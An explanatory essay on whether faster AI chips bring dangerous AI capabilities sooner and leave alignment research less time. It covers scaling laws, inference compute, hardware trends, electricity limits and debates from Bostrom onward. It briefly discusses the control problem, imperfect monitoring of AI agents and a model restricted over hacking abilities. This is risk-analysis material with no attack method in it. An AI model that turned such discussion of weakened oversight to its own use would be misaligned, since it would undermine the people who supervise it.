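# Faster AI Hardware, Earlier Advanced AI and the Time Left for Alignment Research

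## What does the argument say?

AI hardware is the chips, memory and networking on which developers train and run AI models. It has improved for decades, and models have grown more capable as developers have put more of it to work. Some people who study the dangers of advanced AI think faster hardware progress is bad news for exactly that reason. Their worry is about timing. If powerful AI systems arrive earlier, researchers have less time to learn how to make them safe. Spelled out, the argument has five premises:

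1. AI hardware improves faster than people expected.
2. AI developers get more computing power as a result.
3. With more computing power, they build more capable models sooner.
4. Alignment research, the work of making AI systems do what people intend, does not speed up by as much.
5. So researchers have done less of that work when dangerous capabilities arrive.

Each premise can fail while the others hold. Premise 1 is false if everyone expected the improvement, because forecasts and research plans would already allow for it. Premise 2 is false if a chipmaker designs a far better chip but prices it so high that a developer's budget buys no more computing power than before. Premise 3 is false if developers get the extra computing power but use it to serve customers, or if their methods no longer gain much from it.

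Grace (2022), in *Let's think about slowing down AI*, collected the reasons people gave for thinking that fast progress might be safer, and two of them challenge premises 4 and 5. The first is that safety work may go best just before someone builds the risky system. Losing earlier years would then matter little, which would undercut premise 4. The second is that speeding up now might force slower progress later, so that better models come sooner but the dangerous ones arrive when they would have anyway. Premise 5 would then be false, even though it seems to follow from the other four.

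The first three premises concern chip prices, the size of training runs and test scores, all of which can be measured. The last two are about the pace of a research field that has no agreed unit of output, and they compare the actual world with one in which hardware improved more slowly, so data on chip performance cannot settle them. It is still possible to calculate exactly how much faster alignment research would have to go to make up for the lost time. Suppose dangerous capabilities were 60 months away and better chips cut that to 48. Alignment researchers would then have to work 25% faster to get the same amount done in time. If they speed up by only 10%, they will get less done and the argument holds.

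### Chips, compute and alignment

A modern AI model is a neural network, a very large set of numbers called weights that a computer combines with an input, such as a question, to produce an output. Nearly all of this calculation is multiplication and addition. An AI chip does far more of these operations at once than an ordinary processor. Memory beside the chip holds the weights, and networking joins thousands of chips so they can work on one model. "Compute" is the amount of calculation available or used. Engineers count it in floating-point operations (FLOP), each of which is one addition or multiplication of two numbers. Price-performance is how much compute a dollar of hardware buys.

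Developers use compute in three ways. They use training compute to make a model, repeatedly adjusting its weights until it does well on its training material. They use inference compute to run the finished model for users, and experiment compute to test ideas before committing to a large training run. This last use matters for the argument, though outsiders easily overlook it. *Modeling Progress in AI* (2015) points out that faster hardware lets researchers run more experiments, and more varied ones, in the same time. That speeds up their search for better algorithms, in addition to anything the hardware does for a single model. So some of what looks like progress in software may be a delayed effect of faster hardware.

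Better software counts as algorithmic progress when it gives the same result with less compute. Researchers combine hardware and algorithmic progress in a measure called effective compute, which is training compute multiplied by the gain from algorithmic progress. For example, suppose a developer trained a model with 100 units of compute last year. This year, better chips supply 300 units for the same money, and a new training method needs half as much compute for the same result. Effective compute is then 300 × 2 = 600 of last year's units. If the chips had only doubled in price-performance, it would be 400. The unexpected hardware gain therefore multiplies effective compute by 1.5, regardless of how much algorithms improved.

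A timeline is a forecast of when AI will reach a stated level of capability, and timelines "shorten" when the forecast date moves earlier. Alignment means both making AI systems pursue the aims their developers and users intend and being able to tell that they do.

The "dangerous capabilities" in the argument are the next few steps beyond what AI models can do in December 2026. Models already work as agents, alone or in large teams, carrying out long tasks with little supervision. They often finish software jobs that would take a skilled person a day or more, and they have solved some of the most famous open problems in mathematics. They write most of the code at the leading AI companies and do a growing share of the research there. Those companies also have stronger models that they have not released. Methods for aligning and monitoring all these systems are still imperfect.

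### From forecasts to worries

The first half of the argument is much older than the second. In *When will computer hardware match the human brain?*, Moravec (1998), a roboticist at Carnegie Mellon University, claimed that AI improves at the pace its researchers get faster machines. He then estimated how fast a machine would have to be to match a person. The calculation starts from the retina, the sheet of nerve tissue at the back of the eye, because robot-vision programs do a similar job. The retina detects edges and motion at about a million points, ten times a second. A program needs about 100 instructions for each detection, which makes 1,000 million instructions per second (MIPS). The brain is about 100,000 times as large as the retina, so Moravec estimated that matching it would take 100 million MIPS and expected cheap machines of that power in the 2020s.

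Moravec checked his estimate for the brain against Deep Blue, the IBM machine that had beaten the chess champion Garry Kasparov the year before. Its special-purpose chips did the work of about 3 million MIPS, a thirtieth of that estimate. Moravec thought it plausible that a great player uses about a thirtieth of the brain's power for chess. He chose that guess to fit the estimate, so it adds little support.

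The more useful part of the paper today is its history of AI computing, which shows that premise 2 failed for thirty years. Between 1960 and 1990, computers in general became about a hundred thousand times more powerful, but the typical AI program still ran on about 1 MIPS. Funding had shrunk, more research groups shared it, and laboratories used the improvement to buy cheaper machines rather than more powerful ones. The power available to a single program rose rapidly only after 1990, reaching 30 MIPS by 1994 and 500 by 1998. Moravec credited this increase with the sudden progress in reading text, recognizing speech and driving.

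In *The Law of Accelerating Returns* (2001), the inventor Ray Kurzweil reached a similar date by a different method. He estimated the brain's computing power by multiplying 100 billion neurons by 1,000 connections each and 200 calculations per second in each connection. The result is 20 million billion calculations per second, about 200 times Moravec's figure if an instruction counts as one calculation. Kurzweil expected $1,000 to buy that much computing power around 2023. The two dates are close despite this gap because, by Kurzweil's reckoning, computing power per dollar was then doubling every year. At that pace, a hundredfold difference shifts the date by only about six years. For the same reason, any hardware surprise affects timelines less than the raw multiple suggests.

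Kurzweil called enough computing power "a necessary but not sufficient condition" for human-level intelligence, which would also require software. He favored getting that software by scanning the brain in detail and copying it.

### Bostrom on whether faster hardware is good

Moravec and Kurzweil tried to predict when machine intelligence would arrive, and the philosopher Nick Bostrom asked whether an earlier arrival would be good. In *Superintelligence* (2014), a book about machines that far surpass human intelligence, he reasoned that faster computers make machine intelligence easier to create, so it arrives sooner. He thought this was probably bad, because it leaves less time to solve the "control problem", the question of how people could control what such a machine does, and less time for civilization to mature. But he left the matter open, because a superintelligence could remove many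 other threats to human survival, and if those threats are grave enough, it might be better to have it early.

Bostrom had other reasons for concern besides lost time. Hardware can substitute for software, so faster machines could let less skilled people build a dangerous system. Builders could also use brute force, for example by generating huge numbers of candidate programs and keeping the ones that score best, and they may understand the result poorly. Fast hardware progress might also leave an overhang, a stock of machines that new software could exploit all at once. Bostrom concluded that faster hardware progress appears "undesirable from the impersonal evaluative standpoint", which gives people who do not yet exist the same weight as people now alive. *Superintelligence 27*, an installment of an online reading group on Bostrom's book, notes that someone who cares mainly about the living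 has a reason to prefer faster progress, because advanced technology might save them from dying in the coming century. Bostrom called the conclusion tentative and doubted that anyone had much influence over the pace of hardware progress.

Support for premise 4 comes from another passage in the book, on making people cleverer. Bostrom supposed there that solving the control problem would depend mainly on extreme intellectual ability and little on trial and error, while experiments would matter a great deal in building AI. If he is right, better chips speed up AI development but do almost nothing for work on the control problem.

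Many people now think alignment research advances mostly because AI advances, since researchers need powerful systems to study. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) describes this view while arguing against the race to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with roughly the full range of human abilities. If the view is right, slowing AI would also slow alignment research, and much of the benefit of delay would vanish. Whether it is right is probably the most important disagreement in the argument. But even if researchers need powerful models, their work will not necessarily keep pace with them. A team that gets a model a year early still has to design its experiments, run them and interpret the results.

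Others questioned what the extra time is worth. In *Superintelligence 27*, Kenzi Amodei objects to Bostrom treating waiting as fairly safe. Astronomers can detect around 10²² stars and have found no sign of a civilization spreading among them, so some step toward such a civilization must be extremely hard. If that step still lies ahead of humanity, hostile AI is unlikely to be the obstacle, because an AI that took over the galaxy would be as visible as its makers. People should then worry more about other dangers, perhaps unknown ones, which makes delaying AI less attractive. The reasoning is ingenious, but it depends on a disputed way of drawing conclusions from one's own existence, and it does not refute any of the five premises. Amodei also objects that people in the 1960s probably thought they had enough computing power too, and nobody could have told them what they would be missing.

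*Don't worry about superintelligence*, a reply to Bostrom, argues more bluntly that it is rational to assume people will solve the control problem, and that fear of a very improbable disaster should not delay the benefits of AI. A reader who accepts this assumption has no need to ask how much time is left for alignment research, but people who worry about superintelligence dispute the assumption.

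By 2022 some writers were drawing practical conclusions. *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?* (2022) weighs two ways of ensuring that the first superintelligence comes from a large, visible organization with money for safety. Well-funded teams could buy the most advanced hardware, but this might speed up AI and leave less time for alignment. Slowing hardware progress would keep the technology from smaller groups for longer without that drawback. In the same year, Grace listed cutting the supply of compute among the ways to slow AI, whether through rules on production and trade or through the choices of chip sellers. Grace had no strong view on whether anyone should try it, but thought the first guess about slowing some AI research should be "probably".

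### The Stargate plan

In January 2025, however, OpenAI's *Announcing The Stargate Project* (2025) set out a plan to spend $500 billion over four years on data centers in the United States, $100 billion of it immediately. OpenAI described the project as a critical step on the path to AGI, and its chief executive, Sam Altman, called it the "most important project of this era", as Goldman (2025) reported in *Fortune*.

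Nikola Jurkovic posted quotes from the Stargate press conference on LessWrong, a forum for debate about AI and reasoning. One commenter argued that Stargate is bad for anyone who thinks misaligned superintelligence is a risk at all, because every plan the commenter knew of for aligning a superintelligence depends on timing. Some plans need research that has not yet succeeded, and others rely on weaker AI systems to help align the stronger ones that follow. The commenter concluded that a faster supply of compute makes all of these plans harder to carry out.

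The five premises start from better chips, whereas Stargate is a case of more money. It enters the argument at premise 2, and the reasoning after that is the same. The commenter is surely right about the first group of plans, since research that needs ten years suffers if it gets seven. The second group is less clear-cut, because the same data centers can also run the AI systems that those plans rely on for help. The success of these plans depends on how much useful work the helpers do before their dangerous successors appear. More compute could shorten the time between the two but also multiply the work done in it, and the commenter gave no reason to think that the first effect is larger.

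## How does a faster chip lead to a more capable model?

The objection to Stargate assumes in premise 3 that developers with more compute will build more capable models sooner. Faster chips can help them do so in five ways. Developers can train larger models, run more experiments, have a trained model use more computation on each question, or get each answer sooner. Faster chips also make AI cheaper to provide, which leaves developers more money for the other four.

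### Larger training runs

In pretraining, the first stage of training, a model learns to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word) in a huge collection of text. Researchers measure its prediction error with a number called the "loss". *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing* (Raschka, 2026) explains the calculation with the sentence "I really like chocolate". The model is given the first three words, and its loss on the last word is the negative natural logarithm of the probability it gave to "chocolate". The overall loss is the average over many tokens. A model that gave every correct token a probability of 40% would have a loss of about 0.92, and a perfect predictor would have a loss of zero.

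*Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (Kaplan et al., 2020) found that loss falls along a smooth curve as developers add compute, data or parameters (the network's weights). *Deep Learning for Physicists* (2026) calculates from the 2020 figures that doubling the parameters lowers loss by only about 5%, and that halving the loss takes about 10,000 times as many parameters. But the curve held over many orders of magnitude, so developers could use small models to predict how a large one would perform.

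The 2020 paper was less reliable on how to divide extra compute between a bigger model and more text. For ten times the compute, it recommended a model 5.5 times larger and only 1.8 times as much text. Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, trained more than 400 models and concluded that the two should grow at the same rate. They described the loss with this formula:

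L = E + A/Nᵅ + B/Dᵝ

N is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens. E is the loss that even an ideal predictor would have, because nobody can fully predict what a writer will put next. The term A/Nᵅ is the extra loss from having a model of limited size, and B/Dᵝ is the extra loss from training it for a limited time on a limited sample of text. Researchers find the constants A, B, α and β by fitting the formula to their experiments. Adding parameters and data shrinks the last two terms but does not change E.

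Training takes about six operations per parameter for each token, so total compute is roughly 6 × parameters × tokens. Hoffmann and colleagues found that parameters and training text should grow in equal proportion, so ten times the compute is enough for about 3.2 times as much of each. To test this, they trained a model called Chinchilla with the same compute as an earlier model, Gopher. Chinchilla had a quarter of Gopher's parameters and more than four times its training text, and it did better on a wide range of tests.

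A newer formula shows what ten times the compute does to loss. *Universal scaling law* (2026) quotes one that Microsoft AI fitted to its own models this year, in which C is training compute in FLOP:

L = 0.696 + 0.428 × (C/10²²)⁻⁰·¹⁷⁷

Here 0.696 takes the place of E, and the second term combines the other two. At 10²⁴ FLOP the second term is 0.189, so the loss is 0.885. Ten times the compute cuts that term by a third, to 0.126, which lowers the loss by 7%, to 0.822. The next tenfold increase lowers the loss to 0.780, a smaller drop than the first. A chip that doubles training compute cuts the second term, which is the avoidable part of the loss, by about 12%.

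These forecasts have become very accurate. *Universal scaling law* fitted its own curve to a series of small models and to the first 3 of 95 measurements from a model with 2.8 trillion parameters. The forecast extended to about 130 times the compute covered by that data and came within 0.3% of the large model's final loss.

The practical value of a 7% drop in loss to the model's users is much harder to estimate. The best public evidence is *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026), in which OpenAI's chief scientist published the company's loss record for the first time. According to overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026), OpenAI reported a loss of about 0.99 for GPT-3.5, 0.91 for GPT-4, and 0.76 for a model that began producing groundbreaking mathematics. The typical probability given to the correct token therefore rose from 37% to 40% to 47%. This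 modest improvement in prediction accompanied an enormous change in what the models could do. The AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky commented that "not one soul upon the Earth predicted which capabilities would fall where".

A good deal of progress also doesn't show up in loss. Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) points out in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 have similar losses, although OpenAI released them almost three years apart. Most of OpenAI's progress in between must have come from later stages of training and from teaching models to reason before answering. One of those stages, reinforcement learning, also takes compute, because the model attempts problems and the training process strengthens whatever led to success. Microsoft AI (2026) designed its reinforcement learning to keep improving the model over many thousands of steps, with scores rising by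 a similar amount each time the number of steps multiplies by the same factor.

Researchers have also revised the 2022 advice, which led to a rule of thumb of about 20 tokens per parameter. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) stresses that this ratio is best only for getting the lowest loss from a fixed training budget. A developer with millions of users also pays to run the model each time it answers, and larger models cost more to run. *Test-Time Scaling Makes Overtraining Compute-Optimal* (2026) argues that once a developer counts this cost, it is better to train a smaller model for longer. Hoffmann and colleagues also assumed an unlimited supply of text. Faster chips don't increase the supply of good text, and Microsoft AI trained its models on the same data several times.

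Better chips are only one source of larger training runs. In figures updated in November 2026, the research group Epoch AI estimates that the compute used to train frontier language models has grown fivefold a year since 2020, through more chips, longer runs and better chips. Training costs grew 3.5-fold a year. These figures imply that a dollar bought about 1.4 times as much training compute each year, and that developers got the rest of the growth by spending more.

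### More experiments per month

Faster chips also speed up algorithmic progress, because researchers can try out more training methods on small models. If each trial takes ten days, a team can run three a month, or six with chips that are twice as fast.

Extra compute for experiments helps more if small trials are a good guide to large models. Earlier researchers found forecasts from small models unreliable. But *Small-Scale Experiments* (2026) reports that, with careful tuning, regular scaling laws appear even in models with a few million parameters, though researchers must extrapolate from them cautiously. If so, a modest amount of extra compute would give researchers a lot of information.

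OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that the number of experiments per active experimenter in August 2026 was the highest in data going back to January 2025. OpenAI links the rise to its researchers' use of coding agents but notes that its compute supply also grew substantially, so it is unclear how much of the rise was due to hardware.

A policy change that same month offers a better clue. OpenAI restricted where researchers could run its Astra model after finding early evidence that it might have critical hacking abilities. Within a week, the chips assigned to reinforcement learning on Astra-class models fell by 59%. Researchers moved work on other models onto the freed chips, which offset about 85% of the drop, so they evidently had more experiments waiting than chips to run them on. These experiments may have been less valuable than the ones they had to stop, but the figures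 don't measure that.

Besides running experiments, researchers have to come up with ideas, build ways to measure the results, find bugs and work improvements into a main training run. OpenAI lists compute as one of several limits on progress and expects it to matter more as agents take over the other work.

### More compute per question

A developer can also make an existing model more capable by letting it work longer. *Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning LLMs* (2026) describes three ways. The model can reason longer before answering, produce many complete answers from which a program picks one, or search through partial solutions and continue the promising ones. Teams of agents combine these methods, with each agent following its own line of work.

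For the UK's AI Security Institute, McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026), in *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, measured how much this helps. They gave six models from Anthropic and OpenAI, released between May 2025 and March 2026, far more tokens per task than testers normally allow. The models could also submit up to 999 answers in each attempt. The gains, averaged over the six models, were:

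| Test | Usual budget, in tokens | Larger budget, in tokens | Gain, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath (expert-level mathematics) | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 |
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert knowledge) | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 |
| TerminalBench (work at a computer's command line) | up to 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 |
| SWE-Bench Pro (software engineering) | up to 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 |
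| HealthBench (medical conversations) | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 |

The low figures in the table mean different things. On the two software tests, the usual budget was already large and McFadyen and colleagues less than doubled it, so there was little room for a gain. On HealthBench, they multiplied the budget by more than 600 and still found almost no gain. The mathematics figure is uncertain because it rests on 12 problems and the gain varied widely between models.

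Their scoring was also generous. A run counted as a success if any of its submissions was correct, but a user who gets 20 different answers still has to work out which one is right. When the team counted only the first or last submission, scores fell on most of the tests. On Humanity's Last Exam, repeated submissions added 25 points when the model was told whether each answer was right, and 9 points when it wasn't. Extra inference compute therefore helps most on problems whose answers are easy to check, such as writing a program that must pass a set of tests.

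More reasoning sometimes makes a model less accurate. *When More Thinking Hurts* (2026) tested two models with 32 billion parameters on 60 problems from a mathematics competition. The accuracy of both rose until they had about 12,000 tokens to think with, then fell. But these models are small by current standards, and newer ones can use far more tokens productively. On FrontierMath, the two oldest models that McFadyen and colleagues tested stopped improving early, while the later ones generally kept improving as their budgets grew. Better training thus makes each unit of inference compute more useful, so a chip that improves both training and inference has a larger effect than either gain alone would suggest.

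Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* found that progress sped up on three of four measures around the time reasoning models appeared. Developers began using more inference compute and more reinforcement learning within the same few months, so it is hard to attribute the speed-up to either one. The fourth measure, which showed no speed-up, allowed models only five attempts and no outside tools.

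### Faster answers

An AI agent works in steps, writing a command, reading the result and deciding what to do next. Extra chips let a developer run more agents at once, but they do not necessarily help any one agent finish its task sooner. That requires the model to produce tokens faster.

Providers have to trade speed against cost. To produce each token, a chip must fetch the model's weights from memory, and this often takes longer than the arithmetic. If a chip serves many users at once, it can fetch the weights once for all of them. This makes each token cheaper, but every user waits longer.

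In June 2026 OpenAI (2026) and the chipmaker Broadcom announced Jalapeño, an inference-only chip designed to ease this tradeoff. OpenAI's *Jalapeño's first results show industry-leading speed and efficiency in AI inference* (2026) compares it with Nvidia systems on three models with public weights. Jalapeño did 1.5 to 1.9 times as much work per watt at full load and returned complete answers 1.7 to 3.6 times faster. Running the reasoning model DeepSeek R1, it could give a single user 700 tokens a second, compared with 169 on the Nvidia system. At those speeds, an agent could get through about 42,000 tokens of reasoning in a minute instead of 10,000.

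OpenAI produced the results itself, though on a public benchmark run by the research firm SemiAnalysis. *OpenAI Jalapeño* (Shan, Xie and Nanos, 2026) reports that OpenAI also invited the firm to its labs to test the chip.

OpenAI reports that at 169 tokens a second, Jalapeño produced 104 times as much output per kilowatt as the Nvidia system. Users get answers at the same speed from both, but the Nvidia system can reach that speed only by serving very few people at once, while Jalapeño can serve many. Fast answers therefore become much cheaper to provide. Measuring by power also favors Jalapeño, which is rated at 700 watts against Nvidia's 1,400. On Kimi K2.5, the largest model in the comparison, OpenAI's figures imply that one Jalapeño chip does only about three quarters as much work at full load as one Nvidia chip. A company short of chips should therefore compare output per chip, while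 output per kilowatt matters more when electricity is scarce.

Faster tokens shorten only the part of a job that the model does. Amdahl's law, named after the computer designer Gene Amdahl, gives the effect on the whole job:

speedup = 1 / ((1 − p) + p/s)

In this formula, p is the share of the original time that the faster part took, and s is how many times faster that part has become. For example, if the model works for eight hours of a ten-hour programming job, and the other two go to running tests, moving files and waiting for a person to reply, p is 0.8. A chip 50 times faster cuts the model's eight hours to just under ten minutes, but the other two hours remain. The job now takes about 2 hours and 10 minutes, so it is about 4.6 times faster. A chip 100 times faster would make the job 4.8 times faster, and no chip could make it 5 times faster. Jalapeño's best result, a speedup of 3.6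 times, would make the job 2.4 times faster.

The share of time the model takes is therefore as important as the speed of the chip. If the model took 95% of the time, the chip 50 times faster would make the whole job more than 14 times faster. People account for some of the remaining time. In OpenAI's research organization in the first half of 2026, over half of the successful agent tasks that would take a person four to eight hours needed at least one human intervention. Companies could save time by intervening less, but this would reduce human oversight somewhat.

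### Cheaper service

Suppose a developer takes in $10 billion a year from a service that costs $6 billion to run. If new chips cut the running cost by a third, the developer has another $2 billion for training and research, even with no new customers. OpenAI makes this case for Jalapeño, saying that revenue could grow faster than the cost of serving users and support more investment in models and infrastructure. *The full stack behind abundant intelligence*, by OpenAI's chief financial officer, Friar, describes a loop in which better hardware and models lead to better products, more demand and further improvement. Friar has an obvious interest in persuading people that spending on chips pays for itself.

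Competition can break the loop, because if rivals get similar chips and everyone cuts prices by a third, customers must use 50% more to keep revenue the same. They may well do so, since customers who want the best results can find a use for cheaper tokens. *The Price of Progress* (Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues, 2025) found that the price of a given level of performance had been falling, but that much of the progress on difficult tests had come from models that cost more to run. This loop is the least direct of the five effects, because it depends on prices and managers' decisions as well as on the hardware.

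### Which effects come first

Once new chips are running, a developer can use them within weeks to give existing models more time on each question and to speed up their answers, without any new training. A completely new chip design takes somewhat longer because engineers must adapt each model to it. OpenAI's team, with help from its coding agents, needed up to two months to get three unfamiliar models running well on Jalapeño. Because faster chips let a developer run a model for longer, a model that looked safe in tests with a small token budget can become more capable after its release.

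Researchers can also start running more experiments within weeks, as OpenAI's quick reshuffle of its chips in August suggests. But what they learn about training reaches users only when someone trains a model with it. Reinforcement learning can begin on a base model the developer already has. Larger pretraining runs take longer, because the developer has to assemble the chips, train for months and then put the result through the later stages. Extra revenue may take longer still to have an effect, since the developer must earn it and then find chips to buy.

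Jalapeño will first affect speed and cost. OpenAI plans to begin using it by the end of 2026, and Axios' *OpenAI says its Jalapeño chip offers spicy performance* (2026) reports that the company expects only a limited number of systems in 2026 and more in 2027. OpenAI will still depend heavily on Nvidia for training, but if it moves enough of its everyday service onto Jalapeño, it could use some of its Nvidia chips for the next training run.

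## How fast is AI hardware improving, and could AI speed it up?

Faster chips account for only about a quarter of the growth in training compute since 2018. Developers got the rest by using more chips and training for longer. These shares come from Epoch AI, which studied 63 models that were among the ten largest by training compute when they came out. It left out models that developers had made by training an existing one further. It then fitted a steady rate of growth to the speed of the chips, the number of chips and the length of the training run:

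| What grew | Growth factor per year | Range |
|---|---|---|
| Speed of each chip | 1.41 | 1.36 to 1.48 |
| Number of chips | 1.69 | 1.50 to 1.91 |
| Training time | 1.53 | 1.37 to 1.71 |
| Training compute, measured directly | 4.17 | 3.74 to 4.62 |

Epoch AI calculated the ranges by repeating the estimate 500 times on random resamples of the models and dropping the top and bottom tenth of the results.

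The first three factors multiply together, so their shares of the total must be calculated with logarithms, which turn multiplication into addition. The natural logarithms of 1.41, 1.69 and 1.53 are 0.344, 0.525 and 0.425, which sum to 1.294. Chip speed therefore contributed 0.344/1.294, or 27%, the number of chips about 40%, and training time about a third.

Multiplying the three factors gives only 3.65, though, well below 4.17, because some data are missing. Epoch AI might know which chip a developer used but not how long training took, so each trend is estimated from a slightly different set of models. For models with all three figures, the product grew 4.27-fold a year, which is statistically indistinguishable from the direct measurement.

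Epoch AI also looked at utilization, the share of a chip's theoretical speed that a training run achieves. It seems to have risen about 1.1-fold a year, which would account for 7% of the growth, but only 22 models had usable data, so Epoch AI left it out. The other results change fairly little when the sample changes. The number of chips accounts for somewhat more of the growth (48%) if the analysis uses the five largest models of each period instead of the ten largest. Starting in 2017 raises the growth in chip speed to 1.6-fold a year.

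The 27% is a share in an accounting exercise and doesn't measure how much compute developers would have lost if chips had stopped improving. Faster chips usually cost more, so higher prices offset part of the gain in speed. On the other hand, developers might have spent much less on AI if slower chips had given them worse models. A calculation based on money gives a similar share. By Epoch AI's figures for compute and training costs since 2020, more compute per dollar accounts for 22% of the growth.

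Training time can't keep growing at this rate. Epoch AI expects that the end of this trend could slow the growth of compute after 2027, unless developers make up for it with more chips. During a very long run, a rival can start later with better chips, more money and better methods, and still finish first. Suppose that each year these improvements let a new run do eight times as much in the same time, and that a run can't adopt improvements made after it starts. The best length for a run is then 1/ln 8 years, or about six months. If faster hardware progress raised that factor from eight to eleven, the best length would fall to five months. Faster progress in chips therefore gives developers a reason to train for slightly less time, which cancels a small part of the benefit of better chips.

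### Speed per chip, per dollar and per watt

Suppose a new chip is three times as fast as the old one, costs twice as much and draws 2.5 times the power. A developer with a fixed budget gets 1.5 times as much compute from it. One that can get only a fixed number of chips gets three times as much, and one with a fixed supply of electricity gets only 1.2 times as much. How much hardware is "improving" depends on what developers are short of:

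| Measure | Latest estimate of growth | Doubling time | Matters most when the limit is |
|---|---|---|---|
| Speed per chip | 36% a year | 2.3 years | factory capacity |
| Performance per dollar | 49% a year | 1.7 years | money |
| Performance per watt | 40% a year | 2 years | electricity |

The figure for speed per chip comes from Rahman's *The computational performance of machine learning hardware has doubled every 2.3 years* and covers arithmetic on 16-bit numbers. Chips can also run faster by using shorter, less precise numbers, and switching to these probably accounts for some of the 41% growth in the speed of the chips that developers trained on.

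Performance per dollar is the measure with the most recent data. Epoch AI divided the combined computing power of the AI chips sold in each quarter from 2023 to 2025 by what buyers paid for them, adjusted for inflation. It estimates that performance per dollar grew by 49% a year, with a range of 36% to 66%. Growth was only 6% a year until mid-2024, while buyers spent most of their money on Nvidia's H100. Performance per dollar then roughly doubled in a year as they moved to the next generation, Blackwell. The 49% estimate is uncertain because the data include only one such jump, and comparing just the first and last quarters gives about 40%.

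The estimate for electricity is older. Rahman wrote *Leading ML hardware becomes 40% more energy-efficient each year* before Blackwell chips shipped. The International Energy Agency (IEA), which advises governments on energy, estimates a slower rate in *What the data centre and AI boom could mean*, with the efficiency of AI chips having doubled every two and a half to three years, or improved by 26% to 32% a year.

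All of these rates are slow compared with the fall in the cost of using AI. Gundlach and colleagues found that the price of achieving a given test score drops five- to tenfold a year, so a 49% annual gain in price-performance would explain between a sixth and a quarter of the fall. Better algorithms and competition between sellers account for the rest. *The AI and energy nexus continues to evolve rapidly*, from the IEA, estimates that energy use per task has fallen at least tenfold a year. A 40% gain in chip efficiency would be about 15% of that.

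Peak speed is also a poor guide to how much work chips do for users. In November 2026, Epoch AI's *AI scaling* reported that the world's capacity to run AI agents had grown 4.6-fold in a year, while its capacity for 8-bit arithmetic had grown only 2.6-fold. Faster memory, better networking and better software presumably explain the difference. Chipmakers have begun to reflect this in their advertising. In September, a Qualcomm executive called tokens per watt "the new key metric in this AI war" (Albertson, 2026, *Full speed ahead*).

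### How much of the gain reaches developers

Pass-through is the share of a hardware improvement that turns into extra compute for AI developers. If chips become twice as good and developers end up with 60% more compute than they would have had otherwise, pass-through is 60%. It was close to zero for AI researchers from 1960 to 1990, according to Moravec. It can exceed 100% if investors put in more money because chips have improved.

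Chipmakers keep some of the gain by raising prices. Nvidia's GB300 is about 200 times as fast as the P100 was in 2016 and costs about 5.5 times as much, after inflation. On a logarithmic scale, the higher price offset about a third of the improvement, though part of the increase reflects higher manufacturing costs. For its own chips, Google pays only the manufacturing cost plus its manufacturing partner's margin. By Epoch AI's figures, the TPU v6e gives Google about 2.5 times as much performance per dollar as a GB300 gives Nvidia's customers. This exaggerates the technical difference, since an outside customer would pay Google more than cost, but it shows why large developers want their own chips, as OpenAI now has with Jalapeño.

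Factories are another limit. An AI chip needs stacks of high-bandwidth memory, and a process called advanced packaging joins them to the processor. Suppose the world's factories can make 8 million stacks a year, enough for a million chips with eight stacks each. If a new chip is twice as fast but needs 12 stacks, the factories can make enough memory for only about 667,000 of them a year, so the computing power of each year's chips rises by a third instead of doubling. The IEA describes a memory shortage that developed within six months and expects it to last until at least the end of 2027.

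Manufacturers are still increasing output quickly. Epoch AI estimates that the chipmaker Broadcom shipped about 800,000 of Google's TPUs in the third quarter of 2026, about 65% more than in the second. The total computing power shipped doubled, more because of the extra chips than because of the move to faster models. According to Epoch AI, the computing power of AI chips sold worldwide each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024.

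The largest technology companies spent more than $400 billion on capital projects in 2025, and the IEA expected a further 75% rise in 2026. In June, Epoch AI's *AI data centers* reported that capital spending at five of these companies was on course to exceed the cash from their operations in the third quarter of the year. If they can't borrow enough to sustain this spending, performance per dollar will become more important again.

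### Electricity

Chips can't be used until a data center can power them. The IEA's annual World Energy Outlook, published in November 2026, projects that data centers will use about 1,000 terawatt-hours of electricity a year by 2030, twice the current level (Kitson, *CO₂ emissions from data centres will rise by 70% by 2030*, 2026). The IEA warned that the expansion is straining power grids and the supply of equipment. The projection assumes that governments keep to their stated policies (Euronews, *Data centre energy demand could double by 2030, IEA warns*, 2026). It is slightly higher than the 950 terawatt-hours the IEA projected earlier in the year.

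Developers would like to build faster than that, but the tightest limit probably varies by company and region. Some may lack chips, and others the power to run them. Morales (2026), in *AI data center power demand will double by 2030*, puts the combined capacity of 93 large AI sites in the outlook at around 50 gigawatts and concludes that grids are the real bottleneck, not chips. This seems too simple, because the IEA's *Key questions on energy and AI* (2026) lists memory and advanced packaging among the bottlenecks, along with gas turbines, transformers, grid connections and new transmission lines, with delays of two to six years.

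Some American data center developers are trying to avoid relying on the grid by burning natural gas on site. The IEA calculates that they need 30% to 70% more generating capacity than the data center uses, because its demand swings sharply and the supply has to be reliable. They also have to wait for turbines, and turbine orders rose by 70% in 2025. About a fifth of these projects had begun clearing land or building.

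A rough calculation shows that hardware improvements would supply a larger share of compute growth if electricity does become the limit. The IEA expects AI-focused data centers to use three times as much electricity in 2030 as in 2025, or about 25% more each year. If performance per watt rises by 40% a year across all their chips, compute grows by about 74% a year, much more slowly than now. Chip efficiency then supplies 60% of that growth, and at least half even with the IEA's slower estimates of efficiency gains. In the training runs since 2018, chip speed supplied only 27% of the growth. An unexpected jump in efficiency could therefore matter considerably more in the next few years than the historical shares suggest.

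The calculation wrongly treats the IEA's projection as a fixed supply of power. Developers who found a way to use much more compute would offer higher prices for electricity, and some would get the extra power they needed.

### Replacing old chips

Buyers switch to new generations of AI chips quickly. In Epoch AI's data, the H100 line accounted for about 86% of chip spending in the last quarter of 2023 and 1% two years later. By then, the GB300, which first appeared in the data in the second quarter of 2025, accounted for more than half.

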